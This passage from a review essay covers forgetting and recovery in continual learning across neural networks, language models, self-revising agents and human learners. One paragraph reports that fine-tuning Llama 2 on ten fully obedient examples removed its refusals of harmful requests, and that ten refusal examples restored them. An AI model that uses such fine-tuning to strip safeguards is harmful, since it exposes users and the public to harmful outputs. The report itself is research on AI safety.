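The forgetting score makes the small network look better than it was. The network's success rate fell from about 67% to 13%, so it lost most of its initial ability and learned little that it could later forget.

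Hu and colleagues explain that supervised training copies demonstrations even when they contain actions the model would almost never have chosen, which can require large changes to the model. Reinforcement learning, they explain, adjusts the probabilities of actions the model already tries, so the model's behaviour tends to stay close to what it was.

Model size matters because random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so most updates for a new task should barely affect what the model has already learned. The researchers estimated how strongly a new task's gradient would disturb what each model had learned in pretraining. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one.

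Adapters do more than limit the number of directions in which the weights can change. With larger adapters, the changes in each layer spread over about 303 directions on average, close to the 325 for training all the weights, yet forgetting was only 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues point out that training all the weights changed some layers far more than others. But by one measure it also changed the weights about ten times as much overall as the adapters did, so the comparison can't separate the effect of uneven changes from the effect of large ones.

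Pretraining does not prevent forgetting under supervised training. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that two large models' success rates on earlier tasks fell by about 70 and 75 points in one set of simulated tasks, although a few more training steps restored lost skills. Replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training data, reduced the loss to less than half a point when about 20% of each old task's data was stored. With 2% stored, the pretrained models lost 10 to 20 points on average, compared with 40 to 50 for small networks that started from random weights. Pretraining thus reduces the amount of old material that has to keep returning but does not eliminate the need for it.

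Forgetting was also severe on physical robots. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, used supervised training to teach a pretrained model five tasks for a single robot arm. By the end, its average score was 31.4 out of 100, and it scored 20 and 0 on the first two tasks. With replay, the average was 97.2.

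Storing 2% of the data was enough to prevent forgetting, but the model had to revisit it often. When only 5% of training batches came from the stored data, scores on earlier tasks fell by 21 points on average. Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests underestimate forgetting because the tasks are too similar and the models may already have seen them during pretraining.

This is consistent with the reinforcement learning result, because Zhu and colleagues tested only supervised training, which also caused severe forgetting in Hu and colleagues' comparison. None of these three studies tested reinforcement learning on a sequence of tasks with physical robots. The written instruction identified the task each time, and the main experiments did not cycle through the same tasks. They therefore measure how much a model forgets, but not whether it gets faster at switching.

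### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

A system can forget even if its weights never change. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, language models that carry out tasks by using software. The weights of the agents' model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, stayed frozen, and the agents learned by revising the text and code around it. Tasks arrived in blocks of 50, with no signal when the type of task changed.

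The researchers compared three ways of learning. GEPA rewrites part of the instructions the model receives with every task. Meta-Harness can edit the instructions, the agent's stored notes and the code that runs the agent. ReasoningBank saves notes after each task and gives the model the note that best matches each new task, without changing the instructions.

GEPA produced both the largest gains and the largest losses. On average, it raised performance on each type of task by 6.2 percentage points during that type's own block and lowered it by 4.3 points during other blocks, through interference before the type's own block and forgetting after it. ReasoningBank gained 3.3 points and lost 1.9, while Meta-Harness gained 2.2 and lost 2.1.

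An agent can overwrite a useful rule when the type of request changes. It should ask for necessary information that the user leaves out, but act without asking when the request is complete. GEPA raised accuracy on incomplete requests by 15.5 points, but only 2.5 points of this gain remained after a block of complete requests. The agent asked for the missing information in 29.8% of test cases after the first block and in 11.2% after the second.

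These tasks are compatible because an agent could ask only when something is missing. GEPA instead shifted its instructions toward whatever the current block rewarded, much as the network with a cue shifts toward task 2 in its first block of that task.

ReasoningBank comes closer to the flexible regime because it stores separate notes and selects among them. When the task types were very different, it showed no forgetting, and it never retrieved a note from the wrong type once it had notes of the right one. Complete and incomplete requests, however, are worded almost identically. After both blocks, the agent retrieved a note from the other type in 52% of test cases with incomplete requests, and the gain on these cases fell from 12.5 points to 4.5. The agent still had the right notes, but it selected notes by the wording of the request. The gated network selects its students by their effect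 on the error, which would distinguish two tasks even if their inputs were identical.

Chen, Huang and colleagues also compared blocks with a random mixture of four task types. The table gives the average improvement over the original agent after 200 tasks, in percentage points.

| Method | Blocked | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| GEPA | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| Meta-Harness | 0.8 | 1.9 |

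Mixing tasks usually protects against forgetting in networks that learn by changing their weights, but GEPA lost most of its improvement when tasks were mixed. Rules for different tasks took space from one another in the same instructions. In the mixed stream, the rules for one database shrank from 37% of the text after 50 tasks to about 6% after 200, even though questions about that database kept arriving.

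## When performance on an old task collapses, has the learning been erased?

When a network's accuracy on an old task collapses, its weights may no longer contain the solution, or they may still contain it in a form that no longer affects the output. Accuracy alone doesn't show which has happened. Similarly, an agent that stores notes can give the same wrong answer whether it has deleted the right note or kept it but retrieved a different one.

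Suppose a network answers questions about where people were born by choosing the city with the highest score. For a person born in Boston, it gives Boston a score of 6, Denver 4 and Lyon 1. Training on people born in France then adds 6 to the score of every French city, so the network answers Lyon. It now gets everyone born in an American city wrong, but it still ranks Boston above Denver, and subtracting 6 from the French cities would restore every old answer. If the training had instead scrambled the scores of the American cities, accuracy on the old questions would also be zero, but no single correction would help.

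To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to intervene on the network, for example by retraining it briefly, editing its weights or timing how fast it relearns. As in the earlier test that retrained only the gates, the intervention must not be able to supply the missing answers itself.

### Retraining on other examples

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, built a test that meets this condition. They invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthday, a university and an employer, and trained a language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of them. The model then learned to answer questions about people from those biographies (task 0), which taught it a question format but no new facts. Task 1 used the same format for 20,000 people the model had not seen before, so it had to learn new facts.

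Accuracy on task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of task 1's 62,500 training steps. To find out whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each for one pass through half of the task 0 data, and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so retraining could restore the model's ability to answer questions about birthdays but couldn't teach it the facts in the test. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and copies from the end of task 1 to 96%. The recovery test was also stricter, because it required the whole answer to be right, whereas the original accuracy measurement counted only the first token.

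Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They formally define it as a case where training on task B sharply raises the loss on task A, but further training on data that shares no knowledge with A returns that loss to its original level.

The recovery was not especially quick. At the fine-tuning batch size, one pass through half of the task 0 data takes more than 3,000 steps, over 20 times as many as the collapse. The experiment therefore shows that the facts survived, but not that the model could recover them quickly.

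In another of their experiments, far less retraining restored performance. Training Llama 2, a chat model with 7 billion weights, on ten examples of an assistant that obeys every request lowered its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then raised the score to about 99%. Ten examples are unlikely to teach a model from scratch to recognise many kinds of harmful request, so most of that ability must have survived.

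Zheng and colleagues attribute the losses to task alignment, the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task. In the biography experiment, the first 150 steps of training on the new task changed the weights along nearly the same directions as task 0 had, which suggests that those steps undid what task 0 had taught. Freezing the lowest layers raised the final accuracy on task 0 from 11% to 44%, and replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. Forgetting was much weaker when each new task contained only 20 people.

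### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Old facts can also return without any retraining on the old task. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on two sets of 2,000 invented people, A and B. They split the possible answers to each question in half, using one half for everyone in A and the other for everyone in B. Once the model knew all the facts, they trained it on 500 new people and none of the old ones.

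When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly. When all the new answers came from B's half, recall of B barely changed at first, but recall of A collapsed, recovered, and then eroded. In the transformer with the usual feedforward layers, recall of A fell to 53% by step 30, rose to 93% as the model learned the new facts, and then declined to about 75%. In a simpler version without those layers, it fell to 12%.

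Palit and colleagues explain the three phases with a much smaller model. Each fact *i* has a key, a list of numbers that represents the question:

*k*ᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) *e*ᵢ.

Here μ is a direction that all keys share, *e*ᵢ is a random direction specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In the transformer, the shared part corresponds to the wording shared by all questions about, say, birthplaces. One matrix turns the key into an internal representation, normalisation rescales this representation to a fixed length, and a second matrix turns it into a score for each possible answer.

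The collapse comes from the shared part of the keys. A gradient step on one new fact also moves the representation of every old fact, by an amount proportional to the overlap between their keys. The specific parts are nearly perpendicular, so this overlap is close to α for every pair. At first the model spreads its guesses for the new people over both halves of the answers, although all the correct ones lie in B's half. The errors therefore share one direction, and every old representation shifts toward B's half together, which has the same effect as adding 6 to every French city. When the simpler transformer's recall of A had fallen to 12%, it still ranked the right answer first among those in A's half for 86% of the facts.

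Normalisation explains the recovery. Let *m* be the size of the common shift and *n* the size of the part of a representation that is specific to its fact. Because the total length is fixed, a larger shift leaves less room for the specific part. Palit and colleagues show that the shift changes at a rate proportional to

α*n*(*n* *g*_shared − *m* *g*_specific) / (*m*² + *n*²)^(3/2).

The quantity *g*_shared measures how strongly the shared direction favours the right answers to the new questions over the model's current guesses, and *g*_specific measures the same for the specific parts. *g*_shared is positive only briefly. Once the guesses have moved to the half containing the right answers, the shared direction cannot help the model choose among the answers in that half, so *g*_shared stays near zero.

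The sign of *g*_specific then determines whether the shift grows or shrinks. Early on, the specific parts of the new facts point confidently to wrong answers, so *g*_specific is negative. A larger shift masks these wrong answers and lowers the loss, so the shift grows. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, *g*_specific is positive and the shift masks right answers instead, so gradient descent shrinks it. The old facts have the same shift, so the model can recall them again without further training on them.

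The erosion comes from the specific parts. Their overlaps are small and random but not exactly zero, so each new fact shifts each old one a little, in its own way. Nothing in the equations reverses these shifts, and they accumulate for as long as the new facts produce errors. When the small model gets a fact from A wrong, it gives the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

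The pattern depends on three conditions. If the keys share less structure, or if the new answers come from both halves, only gradual forgetting remains. Without normalisation, the collapse is permanent. The timing in the transformer also fits the explanation. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point of recall from step 34 to step 100, but each time the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then.

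The most direct evidence comes from subtracting the common shift. For each kind of question, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in the answer scores over all the facts in A, then subtracted this average from the scores for each fact. When recall was lowest, this raised it from 53% to 99% in the transformer with feedforward layers, leaving only the slow erosion. One average per kind of question cannot encode where each of 2,000 people was born, so the model must still have contained that information.

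Preventing the collapse does not prevent the lasting damage. When the researchers blocked weight changes along the shared direction throughout the small model's training, recall of A never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45%, compared with 51% under ordinary training. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the other facts from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. The sudden drop in accuracy is therefore mostly reversible, but the slow decline after it is not.

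### The same test in a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo 2, a pretrained language model with one billion weights. The old facts were 422 facts about the real world, and the model recalled 87% of them at the start. The new facts were about either invented people with randomly assigned employers, birthplaces, citizenships and languages, or real products whose manufacturers the model did not know.

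Different prompts can elicit facts in a pretrained model, so there is no single set of scores to correct. The researchers edited the weights instead. They calculated the change in each weight matrix since the start and removed the strongest single direction of that change, which accounted for about 15% of its squared size. As a control, they removed a random direction of the same size. The table shows the percentage of old facts recalled.

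| New facts | Training step | No edit | Strongest direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 |

Recall of facts about invented people partly recovered during training, as in the small transformer, but recall of facts about real products kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to the names. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, but a car model's name hints at its carmaker, so the shared direction remains useful for the products and training never removes it. They acknowledge that the two sets of facts also differ in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model.

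The edit also removed some of the new learning. At step 400, it reduced recall of the new facts from 90% to 40% for the invented people and from 100% to 66% for the products. But the edit did more than return the model to an earlier point in training. When each model recalled 34% of the product facts, the edited one recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one recalled 73%.

### Faster relearning

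A network may also retain learning about a task even when no simple correction can restore its performance. This learning can show up as relearning savings, meaning that the network needs less training to learn the task again than it did the first time.

Zhou measured these savings by giving Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained language model, three matched histories for each of 192 invented facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium.

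| History | What the model trained on |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code, and that another entity's element is zoridium |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium |

The control history accounts for familiarity with the words, and the wrong history adds practice at answering the question about Myrorak's element, but with a different answer. All three versions then trained on about 3,000 unrelated facts. After 100 steps, Zhou taught each version the correct fact and measured how fast it improved.

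The measure was the log-odds of the right answer among eight possible ones, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. Averaged over five points in the first 16 relearning steps, the learned version gained 0.177 nats (the unit of natural log-odds) more than the control. The extra gain multiplies the odds by about 1.19, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 54%. The difference was positive for all three random seeds.

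The wrong version gained almost exactly as much as the control, with a difference of −0.002 nats. Practice with the question alone therefore gave no detectable advantage, although the competing answer may have reduced the wrong version's gain and hidden a small advantage.

The learned version needed about 0.69 fewer training updates than the control to reach a probability of 90%. Zhou estimates this as an 18% saving, relative to the 3.7 to 4.0 updates needed for a fact the model had never seen. The saving is less than one update because these facts were so easy to teach.

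The forgetting was also only partial. When relearning began, the learned version still had an advantage of about 0.4 nats over the control, more than twice the size of the savings. Zhou measured each version's gain from its own starting point, and the savings remained after adjusting statistically for the initial difference. But no training recipe removed that difference without damaging the model, and one that came close left it unable to predict ordinary text. The result also comes from one model trained on invented facts, with three random seeds.

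Savings can remain even after performance has fallen almost to chance. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on German, then switched abruptly to French. Within 4,000 updates, accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word fell to 25.9%. The models scored 25.4% with shuffled audio, so by then they were guessing from the preceding text alone.

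After long training on French, models that had first learned German relearned it to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models trained only on French, and in 12.8% fewer steps than models trained on English and then French. The second comparison shows that the benefit came mainly from German, not simply from having learned another language first.

Plantinga and colleagues traced the relearning advantage to the first four of the 12 layers that process the audio. In those layers, the models' representations of German speech stayed closer to those of German-trained models than French-only training would explain. Swapping these layers with those of French-only models reduced the advantage more than swapping any other group.

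The fall to 25.9% probably overstates the loss. To measure German accuracy during the French training, the researchers connected the changing audio layers to the original, unchanged German output module. That module could fail even if the audio layers still held the same information, because they had started to encode it differently. This problem does not affect the relearning result, which compares how fast whole models learn.

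### Damage that later edits could not repair

Another approach is to find which weights must stay fixed to prevent forgetting. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained several pretrained language models on Korean text, freezing one group of weights in each run, and measured the increase in loss on English text and code.

Much of the forgetting came from the output embeddings. Each token's output embedding is a list of weights that the model compares with its internal state to score the token. Freezing the parts of the output embeddings that received the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of six models, without slowing the learning of Korean. These parts belonged mainly to tokens rare in the new text. Freezing weights with equally small gradients elsewhere in the network made almost no difference.

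These embeddings change because a token can affect the loss even when it never appears. At every position, the model gives each absent token some small probability, and gradient descent lowers its score. If the token never appears as the correct answer, nothing raises the score again. The gradients are tiny, but they nearly always point the same way, and the Adam optimiser turns them into large steps. It divides the average gradient by its typical size plus a small constant ε, so a consistent gradient produces nearly a full step as long as it is much larger than ε. For a typical gradient size of 10⁻⁷, the step is 91% of the maximum with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, but only 0.1% with an ε of 10⁻⁴.

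Han and colleagues made this change only for the output embeddings. It prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight models, the largest of which had 12 billion weights. The exception was the smallest model, which collapsed at its normal learning rate.

The same correction hardly worked when applied after training. The embeddings of absent tokens had drifted mostly in the same direction, so the researchers tried subtracting different amounts of this drift. Across three models, this reversed at most 4.6% of the forgetting, and editing at earlier points in training did no better.

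Han and colleagues explain this by a second change in the same weights. As the embeddings drifted together, each also changed in its own way, which partly compensated for the drift. When they removed the individual changes and left the common drift, forgetting increased by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. Removing the common drift left forgetting almost unchanged and made the model worse at Korean. The drift had become part of how the model predicted the new language, and the rest of the network had adapted to the drift.

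The two studies edited different weights and used different measures, which may explain why this result appears to contradict Palit and colleagues, who recovered most old facts by removing one direction. Palit and colleagues edited the transformer's internal layers and left the output embeddings alone, while Han and colleagues edited only the output embeddings of absent tokens. Palit and colleagues measured recall of facts, which depends on which answer ranks first, while Han and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text, which depends on the exact probabilities of all tokens. Even in Palit and colleagues' small transformers, removing the strongest direction helped less as training went on and the fact-specific changes grew.

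A recovery of under 5% also shows only that one family of edits could not restore the rest, which may still be intact. Han and colleagues did not test how fast the models relearned English, and in Zheng and colleagues' work, models recovered the facts through retraining on other examples, not through a fixed correction. The most we can conclude from the output embeddings is that preventing this damage is much easier than reversing it by editing.

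Where the damage occurs also depends on the new data. When Han and colleagues trained models on English instructions, which contain few unfamiliar tokens, the output embeddings accounted for little of the forgetting in most models, and the feedforward layers accounted for more. Because the location varies, so does the effect of freezing the lowest layers. This helped in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, where old and new people shared the same pool of answers, but it worsened both retention and learning when Han and colleagues tried it on Korean.

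### Quick recovery in alternating training

These results suggest several ways for a network to recover quickly, without a selector, when a task returns after a block of another task. It may only have to reverse a shift that affects all the old answers together, or it may relearn from early layers that the other task left partly intact. If the order is fixed, anticipatory recovery may also help.

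This is another reason to treat faster relearning as weak evidence for the flexible regime, even with controls as careful as Zhou's. The size of the speedup is more informative. Savings of 14% to 18% make relearning about 1.2 times as fast, whereas selection was 20 times as fast as overwriting in the earlier example with two specialised students. The comparison is rough because the networks are so different, and a selector that works badly could also produce a small saving.

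A shared shift is harder to distinguish from a gate. In Palit and colleagues' transformer, one correction per kind of question makes thousands of old facts available again, much as opening one gate makes a whole student available. But this shift is a side effect of learning the new facts, and it shrinks whether or not the old task is about to return, whereas a selector has to respond to the task that is active now.

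A trace of earlier learning can also survive only if the weights have the capacity to store it. The single weight that alternates between +1 and −1 retains no trace, but in the network with the output *w* + *vc*, a trace remains in *v* even when the answer for task 1 has fallen back to 0.

The new tasks in these studies were mostly compatible with the old ones. New people's birthdays do not contradict those already learned, and a model can in principle recognise both German and French. But the gated network's tasks conflicted with each other.

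None of the five studies cycled repeatedly between the same tasks, so they do not show whether recovery becomes faster with each return. Training a network alternately on Palit and colleagues' sets of people over many blocks would test this. Because the sets are compatible, the projection argument for linear models suggests that the collapse should shrink with practice, as the network approaches weights that fit everyone. A network that had learned to select would instead keep changing its answers sharply at each switch, but need fewer and fewer examples to change them back.

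## Do people trained on alternating tasks resemble either kind of network?

People who practise switching between two tasks get faster at it, as the flexible network does. But people can also forget an old rule after learning a similar new one. Whether they learn two tasks better in long blocks or mixed together depends on the tasks.

### Practice speeds up switching but does not make it free

The largest body of data comes from Ebb and Flow, a game on the brain-training website Lumosity. Leaves point in one direction and move in the same or another direction. Their colour and a written label indicate whether the player should report where they point or where they move. The label appears together with the leaves, so players can't prepare for a switch. *A large-scale analysis of task switching practice effects across the lifespan* (Steyvers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) covers 1,000 players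 over their first 60 sessions, and 15 devoted players who had completed between 3,000 and 13,733 sessions.

Players were slowest on the first trial after a switch and sped up over the next few. Practice made them faster overall, but even extended practice did not remove the slowing on that first trial.

Steyvers and colleagues explain the data with a model in which each task has an activation. On every trial, the activation moves part of the way toward a limit:

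new activation = old activation + rate × (limit − old activation).

This equation has the same form as the one for the single weight that follows two targets, but here only the activations change, while the player's knowledge of the tasks stays the same. Each activation multiplies the evidence from its own task, much as a gate multiplies a student's output. Suppose the leaves point up and move down, the label is "pointing", and the activations are 1 for pointing and 0.2 for moving. If the player sees the leaves perfectly, evidence for "up" grows five times as fast as evidence for "down". The player gives the response whose evidence reaches a threshold first.

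When Steyvers and colleagues fitted this model to the data, practice raised the limit on the relevant task's activation and made both activations change faster after a switch. The irrelevant task's remaining activation did not fall, even after 10,000 sessions. If these activations are the human counterpart of gates, practice opens the relevant task's gate wider and makes both gates move faster, but does not completely close the irrelevant task's gate.

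### How close is the match with the gated network?

Sandbrink and colleagues compare the human data with their gated network. With practice, the flexible version adapts faster after a switch, as the players do, while the control without penalties adapts more slowly. The results match only in direction, because speed means something different in each case. A player's reaction time is the time it takes to read a label and choose an answer, which is usually right. The network gets no label, so its first answers after a switch are bound to be wrong, and its speed depends on how much training it needs to correct them. The network also has to learn both tasks from scratch in its early blocks, while the players could already tell up from down.

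Faster switching is weak evidence for gates. Players sped up on all trials, so part of their improvement on switch trials was unrelated to switching. Networks without a learned selector, such as Mayo and colleagues' image network, can also get faster at switching.

A stricter test would give the gated network a cue and compare it with the players on finer details, such as interference from the irrelevant task. In a fully flexible network, the closed gate is near zero, so this interference should almost vanish once a switch is complete, but it persisted in the players.

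### Long blocks can help people learn

Steyvers and colleagues studied practice on tasks that people could already do. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (2018), Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues studied how people learn two new tasks. They had about 200 people decide which trees to plant in two virtual gardens. The trees varied in leafiness and branchiness, and participants had to discover by trial and error that only leafiness mattered in one garden and only branchiness in the other. A picture of the garden identified the task on every trial.

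Everyone trained on 200 trials per garden. One group completed all the trials for one garden before moving to the other. The other groups switched gardens every 20 trials, every two trials or at random. The final test mixed the gardens, used new trees and gave no feedback.

The group with blocks of 200 did best on this test, beating the random group by about half a standard deviation. It kept its advantage even on trials immediately after a switch, although its members had switched only once during training.

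After random training, people were more likely to apply a single rule in both gardens, such as planting any tree that had many leaves and branches in total. That rule works when both gardens call for the same decision but often fails when they don't. This compromise resembles the average of the two teachers in the gated network. By contrast, an image network that Flesch and colleagues trained on the same problem mastered both gardens when they were mixed, but in blocked training it fell to chance on the old garden after each switch.

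Beukers, Collin and colleagues (2024), in *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, found a much larger effect with stories. Each story began in one of two cafés and continued through events that occurred in both. The café determined which event followed which, so if ordering tea led to one event in the first café, it led to the alternative in the second. Participants read 160 stories, either in blocks of 40 from the same café or switching cafés with every story, then 40 more in random order. As they read, they chose between two possible next events.

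| Group | Correct predictions in the final 40 stories |
|---|---|
| Blocked | 88% |
| Alternating | 59% |
| Blocked, replication | 90% |
| Alternating, replication | 65% |
| Alternating, with the café named in every sentence | 68% |

Guessing would give 50%. These figures exclude people who failed attention checks, more than half of those recruited for the replication. Blocked training still gave better results when Beukers and colleagues included everyone. Three further samples who watched animated weddings instead of reading stories showed the same advantage. In the two samples where people could choose among six events, those who had trained on alternating weddings mostly knew which two events could come next. Their typical mistake was to pick the one that belonged to the other kind of wedding.

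In these experiments, a cue made the tasks compatible. A linear network does better with short blocks when tasks are compatible, but people still did better with long ones.

The experiments don't establish how long a block has to be. Beukers and colleagues compared blocks of 40 only with alternation. Flesch and colleagues tested three block lengths and found clear differences only between blocks of 200 and the two schedules that switched tasks most often.

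### When mixing works better

Many studies have found that people learn better from interleaved training. Flesch and colleagues cite examples from sports, translation and mathematics. In some studies of category learning, however, "blocked" means that learners see all the examples of category A and then all those of category B, which would count here as a single task. A benefit from mixing categories within a task does not contradict a benefit from training on two tasks separately.

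Attention may explain the conflicting results on categories. As Beukers and colleagues summarise this explanation, mixing helps people notice small differences between similar categories, while blocking helps them see what the varied members of one category have in common.

Whether blocking helps also depends on the kind of rule. In earlier experiments on category learning, blocking helped when people could put the rule into words, and mixing helped when they had to combine several features. Flesch and colleagues tested this by rotating their rules by 45 degrees, so that each garden's rule depended on leafiness and branchiness together. The advantage of blocking disappeared but did not reverse. People trained in long blocks still had a more accurate idea of each rule's boundary, but they made more random errors, which cancelled out the benefit.

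A second experiment with the original rules supports the same conclusion. Before training, participants arranged pictures of trees by similarity. Those who already sorted them by leafiness and branchiness gained more from blocked training than those who did not.

Task similarity also has an effect. In *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues (2025) found that people trained on two interleaved tasks did worse when the tasks had similar underlying structures than when the structures differed. The evidence for a blocking advantage is strongest when the rule is simple, but no single factor explains all the results.

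### Models that learn better from blocks

Beukers and colleagues propose that people start a new mental model when their predictions fail badly. In their simulation, each "latent cause" is a table of how often one event has followed another. The simulation normally keeps using the current table, but a large prediction error can make it switch to another or start a new one.

After 40 stories in one café, the first story in the other café produces a large error, so the simulation creates a separate table for it. When the cafés alternate from the start, the simulation's predictions are too weak to produce such a large error. It often stores stories from both cafés in the same table, which then gives each of the two possible events a probability of about one half.

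Beukers and colleagues tested a new prediction of this account by giving three groups the same mixture of blocked and alternating stories, with the blocks at the beginning, middle or end. People learned best when the blocks came first, as the simulation had predicted. Those who started with alternating stories apparently formed a poor model that later blocks did not correct.

The account is incomplete. Beukers and colleagues had to make the simulation ignore errors at one unpredictable step in each story to fit the human data. They also point out that failing to separate the cafés does not by itself explain poor learning, because an ordinary recurrent network they trained learned the alternating stories almost perfectly with no mechanism for separating the cafés.

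Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, offer a reason why alternation might be harder for people than for networks. In their model, the signal that identifies the task is sluggish, meaning that it carries over from earlier trials:

*s*ₜ = (1 − α)*x*ₜ + α*s*ₜ₋₁,

where *x*ₜ is the true cue on trial *t*, *s*ₜ is the signal the network receives, and α sets how much carries over. If α is 0.9 and the tasks alternate on every trial, the signal settles at about 0.53 for the current task and 0.47 for the other. The network can hardly tell them apart. In a long block, the old task's signal drops below 0.1 after 22 trials.

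In the small network with output *w* + *vc*, the weights *w* = 1 and *v* = −2 solve both tasks when the cue *c* is 0 or 1. When the cue varies only between 0.47 and 0.53, the network needs *w* = 19 and *v* = −38, which take far more training to reach. The tasks are still compatible in principle, but over a short training period they behave almost like conflicting ones.

Sluggishness makes mixed training worse but doesn't prevent forgetting in blocked training. To prevent forgetting, Flesch and colleagues added a Hebbian step, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, after each gradient step. With two tasks, this step gives each hidden unit a positive connection from one cue and a negative connection from the other. The unit then switches off during the other task, which stops gradient descent from changing the weights that feed it, much as a closed gate would.

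With both additions, the network learned better from blocked than from mixed training and made the same kinds of errors as people in the garden experiment. After blocked training, 41% of its hidden units responded to the relevant feature of just one task, compared with almost none after mixed training with a very sluggish signal.

### Was the gated network the first?

Flesch and colleagues' 2023 result weakens Sandbrink and colleagues' claim to have the first simple network that benefits from longer blocks. Flesch and colleagues note that an even earlier model, by Russin and others in 2022, also carried task signals over between trials and used gates to prevent forgetting, although its designers set the gates by hand.

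Another precedent is LCNet, which Lu, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model of Latent Causes* (2023). Its weights store what the tasks have in common, while a separate Bayesian procedure gives each inferred cause its own context signal. LCNet reproduced how blocking affects learning from stories.

A narrower version of the claim still holds. The 2023 network received a task cue on every trial and forgot more when Flesch and colleagues lengthened its blocks. LCNet relies on a separate inference procedure. Sandbrink and colleagues' network has no task cue or separate inference procedure, and longer blocks help its students to specialise because early differences have more time to grow. But Sandbrink and colleagues measured how well the students matched the teachers, whereas the human experiments measured accuracy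 on a mixed test. Their network also does not explain why people do better with blocks when a cue is available, since it never receives one.

### Learning within the input

Large language models can learn a new task from examples in their input without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Ordinary training, which changes the weights, is called in-weight learning. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks*, argue that the order of examples affects the two kinds of learning differently, and that a network capable of both can reproduce the mixed human results.

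The task had 64 items that varied in two features, similar to lines of different lengths and orientations. One feature determined whether an item belonged to category A or B in the rule-like version, while both features did in the rotated version. The networks received 32 items, either in blocks of one category or in random order. As in the studies discussed earlier, the blocks separated categories rather than tasks.

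A network that started from random weights could learn only by changing its weights. It did better with mixed items in both versions, because when items came in blocks, training on category B erased what it had learned about category A. Russin and colleagues then trained another network on many rule-like problems, each with its examples in blocks. With its weights frozen, this network could solve new rule-like problems from examples alone, and it did better when the examples came in blocks.

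Finally, they let the prepared network learn both in context and by changing its weights. On rule-like problems with blocked examples, in-context learning gave nearly perfect answers at once. With almost no errors to correct, the weights barely changed, so the network forgot little. On rotated problems, in-context learning failed, and the errors caused large weight changes. The network again did better with mixed examples. People show the same pattern with simple and complex rules.

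The network showed a blocking advantage because Russin and colleagues had used only blocked examples to prepare it. The experiment shows that one network can have both tendencies, but not why people have them. Their finding about existing language models is more telling. These models also showed a blocking advantage in context when they had to work out where coloured animals belonged on a grid.

In-context learning resembles the flexible regime because the network adapts through fast changes in activity while its weights stay fixed. But the ability to learn in context is itself stored in the weights, so further training can erase it. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, observed this loss in small transformers and ran the same test on people.

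Participants saw a ring of images and numbers and had to give the number that went with a central image. The correct number was always three steps clockwise from the matching image in the ring. They could apply this rule, which works for new images, or memorise the number for each image. Training with many different images led people and transformers to use the rule, and training with a few frequent images led both to memorise. With a mixture of the two, 34% of the people and 62% of the transformers learned both strategies.

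Training order affected transformers and people differently. Transformers that trained on varied images first and repeated ones afterwards learned the rule, then lost it as they memorised. Those trained in the reverse order memorised first, then lost the memorised answers as they learned the rule. People who started with varied images did better on the rule than those who started with repeated ones, and remembered individual images equally well. People could add memorised answers to a rule they already knew, but had trouble finding the rule once they had begun to memorise.

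### Who forgets a rule?

People sometimes show interference too. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) gave about 300 people the task with plants on a dial that Korte and colleagues later used with other networks. The rule to learn was the angle between a plant's summer and winter positions. Task B used new plants, and its angle was either the same as in task A or different by 30 or 180 degrees. Participants then returned to task A. The researchers paired each person with a two-layer linear network trained on the same sequence.

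Every twin network applied the new angle to the old plants when the angles differed by 30 degrees, but none did when they differed by 180 degrees. The networks had learned the similar rule by adjusting the patterns of activity they already used for task A, which made task B easy to learn but caused errors on task A. They learned the opposite rule by forming separate patterns, which took longer but left task A intact. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (2025) also reports interference in a network when two tasks relied on similar but not identical features.

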